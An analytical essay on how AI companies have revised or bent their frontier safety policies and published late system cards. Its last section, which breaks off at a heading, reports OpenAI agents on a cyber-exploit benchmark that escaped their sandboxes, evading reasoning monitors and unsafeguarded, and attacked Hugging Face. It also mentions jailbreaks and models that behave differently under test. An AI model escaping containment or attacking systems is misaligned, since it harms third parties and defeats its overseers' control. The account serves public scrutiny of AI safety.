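Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI, under this version Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

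In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had updated its autonomy tests without amending the policy, though an ambiguous rule might have required an amendment. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. And in one domain, testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy mentioned.

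Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 of the policy, released at the same time, relaxed two of the rules. It extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates.

This comes close to Vaughan's sequence. Anthropic knew it had missed its stated standard by three days, reviewed the departure, found little risk and adopted a looser standard that gave teams three more months between evaluations. But it also had a respectable reason. The short interval had pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of improving them, and the three extra days had gone into better testing. If evaluations became more thorough once teams had twice as long, the change was an improvement.

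The same revision reduced what one threshold required. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought it dangerous enough at that level to need ASL-3.

Other changes went the opposite way. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, but it replaces a fixed pass mark with a judgment.

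In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below.

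### A footnote about insiders

The ASL-3 security standard protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic edited a footnote to the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

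In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic defends the edit by arguing that the few employees able to steal the weights would add little to the risk. ASL-3 mainly guards against large numbers of people with basic training using a model to make weapons. These people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats its safeguards, than through an employee's theft.

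That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard, and the changelog contains no new evidence about insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies and later led Anthropic's rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it meant stopping even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, probably in part because the broader version was hard to meet.

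### Asking the staff

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while the model still fails some of it. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated, and a high score no longer shows whether the model is close to the threshold or past it. Anthropic's tests for AI R&D-4 became saturated, and in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the company turned to surveys of its staff about whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

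In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold's wording had not changed, but the evidence that a model was below it had become less conclusive.

Surveys have some advantages over tests, because people who use a model all day see it lose track of a project or misread an instruction, which a benchmark may not capture. But the respondents work for the company that would have to act if they said yes. Their idea of the job may also change. If a model takes over half of what a junior researcher used to do, staff may come to think of the other half as the real job, and the model will always seem to fall short. A list of the tasks that junior researchers did in 2023 would give them a fixed baseline.

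The answer also depends heavily on what staff are asked. When METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over roughly the past year, however, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. Both figures can be right, because a gain in researchers' productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. A company that relies on surveys can still get very different impressions of the same model depending on whether it asks about productivity or about replacing a colleague.

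As a safeguard against its own uncertainty, Anthropic promised when it released Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a similar analysis of how a model with harmful aims might act. Anthropic therefore did much of the work the threshold would have required without declaring that a model had crossed it.

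### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations.

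The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then at least match. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't have to.

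Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that by the time it reached the higher thresholds, governments would be ready to coordinate safeguards.
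- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A report by the research organization RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but thought this would betray the policy's intent. This point deserves some credit, because a quiet redefinition would have kept the pledge in writing while making it meaningless, and would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

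The third reason is also about competition, because Anthropic could have paused until the safeguards existed if it had been willing to fall behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, cites this remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She also recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

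In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

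### How a strict rule can bend judgment

Karnofsky argues that the old pledge was making Anthropic's risk assessments worse. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the top thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers, which he saw no way to build in that time without slowing development, possibly for years. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would, in effect, have been saying that Anthropic must stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare safeguards on track.

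If Karnofsky is right, a harsh consequence for crossing a threshold can weaken the standard of evidence, because people look harder for reasons to say that a model is below it. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, so the people writing it can be more honest. But a conclusion with no consequence may also give people little reason to act on it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with pushing many departments to cooperate on protection against jailbreaks. He thinks public embarrassment and annoyed managers can still supply enough pressure, but calls this an open question.

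He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, which applied if competitors didn't show restraint. He rejected this partly because other companies might conclude that they could drop their commitments whenever these became inconvenient. NASA did roughly this when it kept a launch constraint on the boosters but waived it before each flight. Rewriting the rule in public is more honest than repeatedly waiving it.

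His account is better evidence than most of the departing employees' statements because he identifies specific thresholds and describes how the pressure worked. But he is also defending a change he led at his own employer. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under the pressure, though the engineers and managers who approved the O-rings would mostly have said the same about their own decisions. An outsider would need to read the assessments to judge whether the calls were reasonable.

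### When has AI progress doubled?

Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant doubling the progress of the models or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which makes the threshold harder to reach. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wants to detect the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing, and acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

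The July text sets a demanding test, which requires the rate of progress to double. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power and better algorithms combined), a year at double that rate would bring roughly an 81-fold increase. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. This is a sensible baseline because it doesn't rise as AI speeds up the work. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

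In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling lay well within the range. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

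Outsiders can't easily check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy later that month. This account is too indirect to settle whether Anthropic considers the threshold crossed.

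The episode is an early test of Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic no longer has to stop when a model crosses this threshold, but it must get an outside review of any Risk Report it has significantly redacted. If fear of a pause distorted its judgment, Anthropic should now find it easier to say that a model has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's framework and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the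 clause stricter than a promise merely to match competitors, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the same framework obliges OpenAI to do, using affordance analysis, which asks whether a text demands, encourages or merely allows an action. Their paper's title states their conclusion, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. OpenAI may still do everything the framework encourages. But if it does less one year, it may not have broken any rule, so outsiders would be unable to point to a departure from the framework.

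The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned a rule that did seem to require safeguards against misalignment, because OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, OpenAI conceded that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

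In its defence, OpenAI also argued that the model had not shown it could work independently for long periods, though the company acknowledged that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability. On its reading, the lack of a good test favoured release. Anthropic had faced similar doubt with Claude Opus 4 and chose the more cautious option, applying ASL-3.

The dispute is weak evidence of normalization, because it isn't clear that OpenAI thought it was departing from its framework or that any later decision relied on this one. But a company that interprets its own ambiguous rule can change what crossing a threshold requires without rewriting the rule, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the model shipped.

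### Two disputes over which rules apply

Google DeepMind promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If she is right, Google was citing evidence about one model to support the release of another.

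xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty turned out to be easier to avoid than it looked. A week after publishing its 50% limit on the MASK test, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counters that loss of control may be a greater risk with models that act on their own. The number stayed the same, but xAI narrowed the set of models it covered. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit, at 49%.

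### Changes in the stricter direction

Companies have also applied their thresholds when doing so restricted their own work and releases. On 1 September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters had reported in August that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It could have argued for a lower rating, as critics thought it had argued its way out of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

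However, OpenAI's highest level is Critical, so any later model with greater cyber abilities would get the same rating as Astra. The framework will need new distinctions for its ratings to keep separating more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing costly decisions the company has made. The list includes aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to Claude Mythos, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a blog post on 30 November 2026, Amodei added a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training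 its next model by at least six weeks, and staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed.

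Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none of the three had answered the survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

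The grades depend on what the reviewers value, and several of them are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights, because its customers can add their own safeguards. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. It also raises a problem that can't be seen in any single company's history. If each developer's commitments depend on what its competitors do, then when one company weakens its commitments, the others have a reason to do the same, even if none of them has learned that the risk is lower.

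### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from normalization of deviance. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalizing deviance. They also expect normalization to loosen procedures and entrench provisions about competitors, and learning to qualify or strengthen the thresholds. They suggest coding the published revisions but have not yet done so. The table is a first attempt at this, using the main revisions at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

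| Date | Old text | New text | Stated reason | Preceding event | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Full evaluations every three months | Every six months | Short interval led to rushed testing | Evaluations three days late | Looser |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Self-replication triggers stronger safeguards | It triggers more testing and preparation | Ability less dangerous than assumed | First year under the policy | Looser |
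| Oct 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for AI research | New threshold | AI could outpace efforts to evaluate it | None named | Stricter |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | No threshold for help to state weapons programmes | New threshold | Clarify when stronger safeguards apply | None named | Stricter |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Define the next level's tests in advance | Reconsider thresholds after each upgrade | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | None named | Looser |
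| Apr 2025, OpenAI | No clause on competitors | Requirements may change if a rival lacks safeguards | Risks may change | None named | Looser |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard leaves out a few insiders | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff adds little risk | Claude Opus 4 due that month | Looser |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | No training or release without adequate safeguards, apart from an escape clause | Duty to delay depends on competitors | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, safeguards too hard alone | AI R&D-4 harder to rule out | Looser |
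| Feb 2026, Anthropic | No regular Risk Reports | Reports every three to six months | More openness about risk | Useful safeguards report in 2025 | Stricter |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic | Trust has no say over reviewers | Trust approves reviewers | None given in the changelog | None named | Stricter |
| Jul 2026, Anthropic | Unclear whether AI-driven gains count if overall progress is steady | They don't count | Detect self-reinforcing progress | Questions about the definition | Looser |
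| Jul 2026, Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted reports | At least 200 employees see them | Confidentiality as staff numbers grow | Company growth | Looser |
| Nov 2026, Anthropic | New models may help build later ones at once | 14-day wait | Slow down self-improvement | METR's findings; stock market listing | Stricter |

Counting the rows would be misleading, because ending the pledge to pause matters far more than changing who approves reviewers. The events that preceded the changes are more informative. The longer testing interval, the narrower security standard and the end of the pledge all came after Anthropic had found a rule hard to meet, or expected to. Neither of the proposed explanations, news about danger or a competitor's move, fits this well. Vaughan's theory suggests looking for normalization in this situation.

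Timing is a weak guide in any case, because events come so quickly. Suppose that a significant competitive event happens every two weeks on average, and a significant safety finding every 30 days, both at random. The chance that a revision follows at least one competitive event within the previous 30 days is

1 − e^(−30/14) ≈ 0.88

and the chance that it follows at least one safety finding is about 0.63. If the two are independent, about 56% of revisions will follow both, whatever caused them. The November 2026 waiting period did exactly that. It came weeks after METR's findings, which suggests learning, but also weeks after Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had investors to reassure.

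The other predictions don't distinguish between the explanations either. Provisions about competitors have become more important at both companies, as normalization predicts, but Anthropic has also added thresholds, as learning predicts.

A more useful test may be whether the company would still think the old rule wrong if it could easily comply. The change to the self-replication threshold passes this test, because Anthropic concluded that the ability was less dangerous than it had assumed. The longer testing interval may pass too, but the end of the pledge to pause mostly doesn't. Karnofsky still considers protecting model weights extremely important. He opposed the pledge because of the downsides of a unilateral pause and how little he thought it would achieve. Those can be good reasons to change a policy, but they don't show that the risk is smaller.

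Version 3.0 still differs from normalization in an important way because it keeps the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the industry. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. NASA came to see the damage it accepted as normal, whereas Anthropic still states a higher standard and admits that it may not meet it. That standard is a fixed baseline only if the recommendations don't change, and Anthropic expects them to "evolve significantly". The policy's changelog compares each version with the one before, so readers have to add up the changes to see how far the policy has moved since 2023.

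## Safety documents published late or not at all

The system card is outsiders' main source on how a company applied its thresholds, so its timing matters. A bad result or a missing test can still hold the model back if staff have to finish the card before release, but not if they write it once people are already using the model.

Outsiders can't object before release whether a company publishes its safety document on launch day or weeks later, but publishing on launch day shows that the company had written up its results before releasing the model. When the document comes weeks later, readers can't tell whether the tests were late or only the write-up.

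xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which came six weeks after the model, covers the versions "now available to our customers" and the safeguards in place when xAI wrote it. On a test of virology laboratory knowledge, the consumer version answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for human experts. (The comparison is rough because xAI used only the text questions.) xAI also describes filters that block help with biological weapons, but a reader can't tell from the card whether those filters were already running on launch day.

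### Four releases in 2025

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | "Limited release" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | Full report only after general availability |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | Tests done internally |

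OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, for Pro subscribers. It ran on an early version of o3. The next day, in an update to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model rigorously and rated it Medium risk. It promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who pay for a cheaper plan. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from the time, said the launch went strongly against the spirit of commitments that AI companies had made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

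The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI's first tests had shown ways to improve its methods, so OpenAI used the delay to do more human probing and automated testing before widening access. The delay probably improved the card, but Pro users already had the product during some of this testing.

Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released it without a safety report, despite promises to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Google's announcement didn't mention safety. The model card that Google later published was six pages long. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter.

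OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1 (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Microsoft's *Grok 4* product page dates xAI's Grok 4 to 9 July. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

### How a label removes a requirement

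A company that has promised to publish safety reports for major public releases can call a model a "limited release", "experimental" or "not a frontier model" and maintain that the promise doesn't cover it. NASA did something similar with the foam strike of October 2002, when it classified the problem as an "action" instead of an anomaly, which let the next shuttle fly before engineers had found the cause.

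Each label can have a good reason. A limited release exposes fewer people to a fault, and the company can learn from how they use the model. If a new model is weaker than one the company has already tested, another full set of dangerous-capability tests may add little. But these labels describe how finished a product is, who can buy it or how it ranks against other models, none of which determines how dangerous it is. Google, for example, called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while advertising it as ahead of its rivals.

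OpenAI later published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 when it brought the model to ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored much higher, 0.96, on jailbreak prompts written by people. As the StrongReject result shows, a less capable model can be easier to misuse than a more capable one, so "not a frontier model" is a weak reason to skip a safety report.

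The June 2025 edition of Google's model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), lists an experimental version from March, a preview version from May and a generally available version. The first edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), put off the detailed technical report until general availability. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) describes this as Google's general practice and adds that the company kept some safety findings for a separate audit.

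Under such a rule, a model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

### Did the delays continue in 2026?

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 5 March | 5 March | None |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | Announced 8 April, dated 28 April | Up to 20 days |
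| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 9 July | 9 July | None |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 9 July | Undated | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September, limited | 3 September | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September, limited | 13 October | 13 days |

The delays got shorter but didn't end. OpenAI published both of its cards in the table, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on release day. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations (*GPT-6 Astra*), so it could have called this a limited release and postponed the card, as it had with deep research.

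It is less clear whether Meta published its safety report for Muse Spark late. Meta announced the report in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) on the day it released the model, but the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 20 days later. If Meta published an earlier version on release day and then revised it, there was no delay. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated the day Meta released that model.

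Meta also wrote a separate report for Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the mode brought no qualitatively new risks. In February, by contrast, Google had first replied to questions about its updated Deep Think mode by pointing to the evaluations of the underlying model.

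Google gave Argon first to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. It published its main safety report 13 days later, along with a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. As with deep research, access came before the safety document. But Argon's initial release was more convincingly limited, because it went to a small group of vetted security specialists rather than to everyone willing to pay for a Pro subscription.

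Grok 4.5 may be the worst case. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model launched without a model card, but this is weak evidence because Park appears to be an AI byline. SpaceXAI did publish a model card, but it is undated.

Comparing the two tables exaggerates the improvement. The 2025 cases were chosen because they caused complaints, but OpenAI also published cards on time that year, including one for o3, which it launched two days after releasing GPT-4.1 without a card. The 2026 table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 because their card dates are unconfirmed, so it includes no Anthropic model.

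### What the documents report

Google's reports have grown much longer. In November 2025, the company published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which had more information than earlier cards, and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks. For Argon, it published a 14-page card and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its new sections assess how far Google DeepMind has automated its own AI research and whether people could lose control of its models.

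Readers can't always use the results in a long report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the long report but found many scores he couldn't interpret. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a company can choose a new baseline for each measure, it can report progress in every model card even if its newest model is worse than one of its predecessors.

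According to the shorter card, the red-teaming results satisfied the "required launch thresholds". Readers would need the thresholds and the scores to know by how much the model passed, or whether the thresholds had changed since the last model.

OpenAI's deep research card from February 2025 covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, including persuasion. Its o3 card two months later, the first under its revised framework, dropped persuasion and covered only the other three. OpenAI openly revised its policy, so nobody skipped a required test, but readers can no longer use that part of the cards to follow how persuasive its models are becoming. OpenAI now reports much more in other areas. The Astra card has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test, and how well people can monitor its reasoning, with outside evaluations by the UK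 AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

xAI changed the purpose of its cards. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, it set out to assess the model's safety, under the headings of malicious use and loss of control. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI gives the primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, so that customers know where it is most useful. A card can do both jobs, but a company that treats it mainly as a product guide has less reason to include bad news.

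Companies can also change cards they have already published. OpenAI's online deep research card is still dated February 2025, but it now includes a table of thresholds that seems to come from the framework OpenAI adopted that April. Google DeepMind's list gives each card only one date, "published or updated", so Gemini 2.5 Pro appears under 27 June 2025, three months after its release, and the list no longer shows the first edition's date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a public change log, which solves this problem if the company keeps it complete.

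### Was lateness becoming normal?

The companies had promised safety reports for "all new significant model public releases", a loose standard that leaves room to argue over "significant" and "public". They clearly knew the documents were missing, because OpenAI announced its delay the day after launch and told reporters there would be no card for GPT-4.1. It is less clear that they saw this as a departure from the standard, since the labels let them claim that the promise didn't yet apply.

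Google stated in the model card itself that a detailed report would come "once per model family's release". Because Google published this rule, the practice fits normalization better than concealment. Fortune reported a governance expert's concern that, under the rule, fine-tuned versions might get no evaluation results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original.

The evidence is weakest on whether one late card became the baseline for the next. Google comes closest to this pattern, having used the experimental label for Gemini 2.0 Pro and then for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no public document cites the first case to defend the second, and Google's later reports became fuller. OpenAI gave different excuses for deep research and GPT-4.1, and its 2026 cards came out on time. A moving baseline should have made delays longer or more common. I think the 2025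 cases at these companies look more like convenient exceptions than a steadily declining standard. xAI is harder to judge because the Grok 4 card was its first, according to ailabwatch in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so it had no earlier practice to drift from.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, according to The National Law Review. The law affected some company documents. xAI (2025) stated in its December 2025 framework that it complied with the California act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also links five companies' fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union, though it describes those frameworks as weak.

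If companies can publish safety documents on release day once the law requires it, they could probably have done so in 2025, at least for models they had finished testing. That would mean the earlier delays happened because companies put launches ahead of a voluntary promise that had no fixed deadline. A company can gradually stop keeping such a promise without anyone deciding to break it.

But the law is only one possible cause. Google began publishing fuller reports in November 2025, before California's rule took effect, though companies could already expect it. Google had also faced months of public criticism over the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay. The company says it expanded the Argon report because capabilities are advancing quickly and the risks call for more transparency. xAI may have needed time to produce its first card, although its handling of Grok 4.5 suggests that neither experience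 nor the law solved the problem.

Looking at models the law doesn't cover would help separate these explanations. If companies also publish prompt, detailed cards for those models, criticism or a real change of practice is probably much of the reason. If they publish cards on time only where the law requires it, the voluntary standard is no stronger than it was when OpenAI released GPT-4.1.

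## Warnings passed over at OpenAI in May to July 2026

In a technical report published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI gave dates for what its staff had noticed before the attack on Hugging Face and what they had done about it. Outsiders usually have to guess what an AI company's staff knew when they made a decision, and the report partly removes the need to guess in this case. OpenAI had reason to word it carefully. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Alabama's attorney general had just subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI still disclosed three occasions in the seven weeks before the attack when staff found agents outside their limits and the agents were soon active again or had never stopped.

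### A test with the safeguards off

The agents were copies of AI models, each working on its own task with software tools. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most were meant to keep agents apart, and many also cut them off from the internet. In July the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, some of which may be impossible.

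OpenAI ran ExploitGym without many of the safeguards it gives customers, because the test can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. The reason was sound, but running without those safeguards left the sandbox as almost the only thing containing the agents. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

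OpenAI had another safeguard, automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations, according to its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the technical report.

So OpenAI had knowingly accepted less protection in tests than in its products, assuming that the sandbox would contain the models. The warnings in May, June and July were all evidence against that assumption.

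### Late May: agents on the internet

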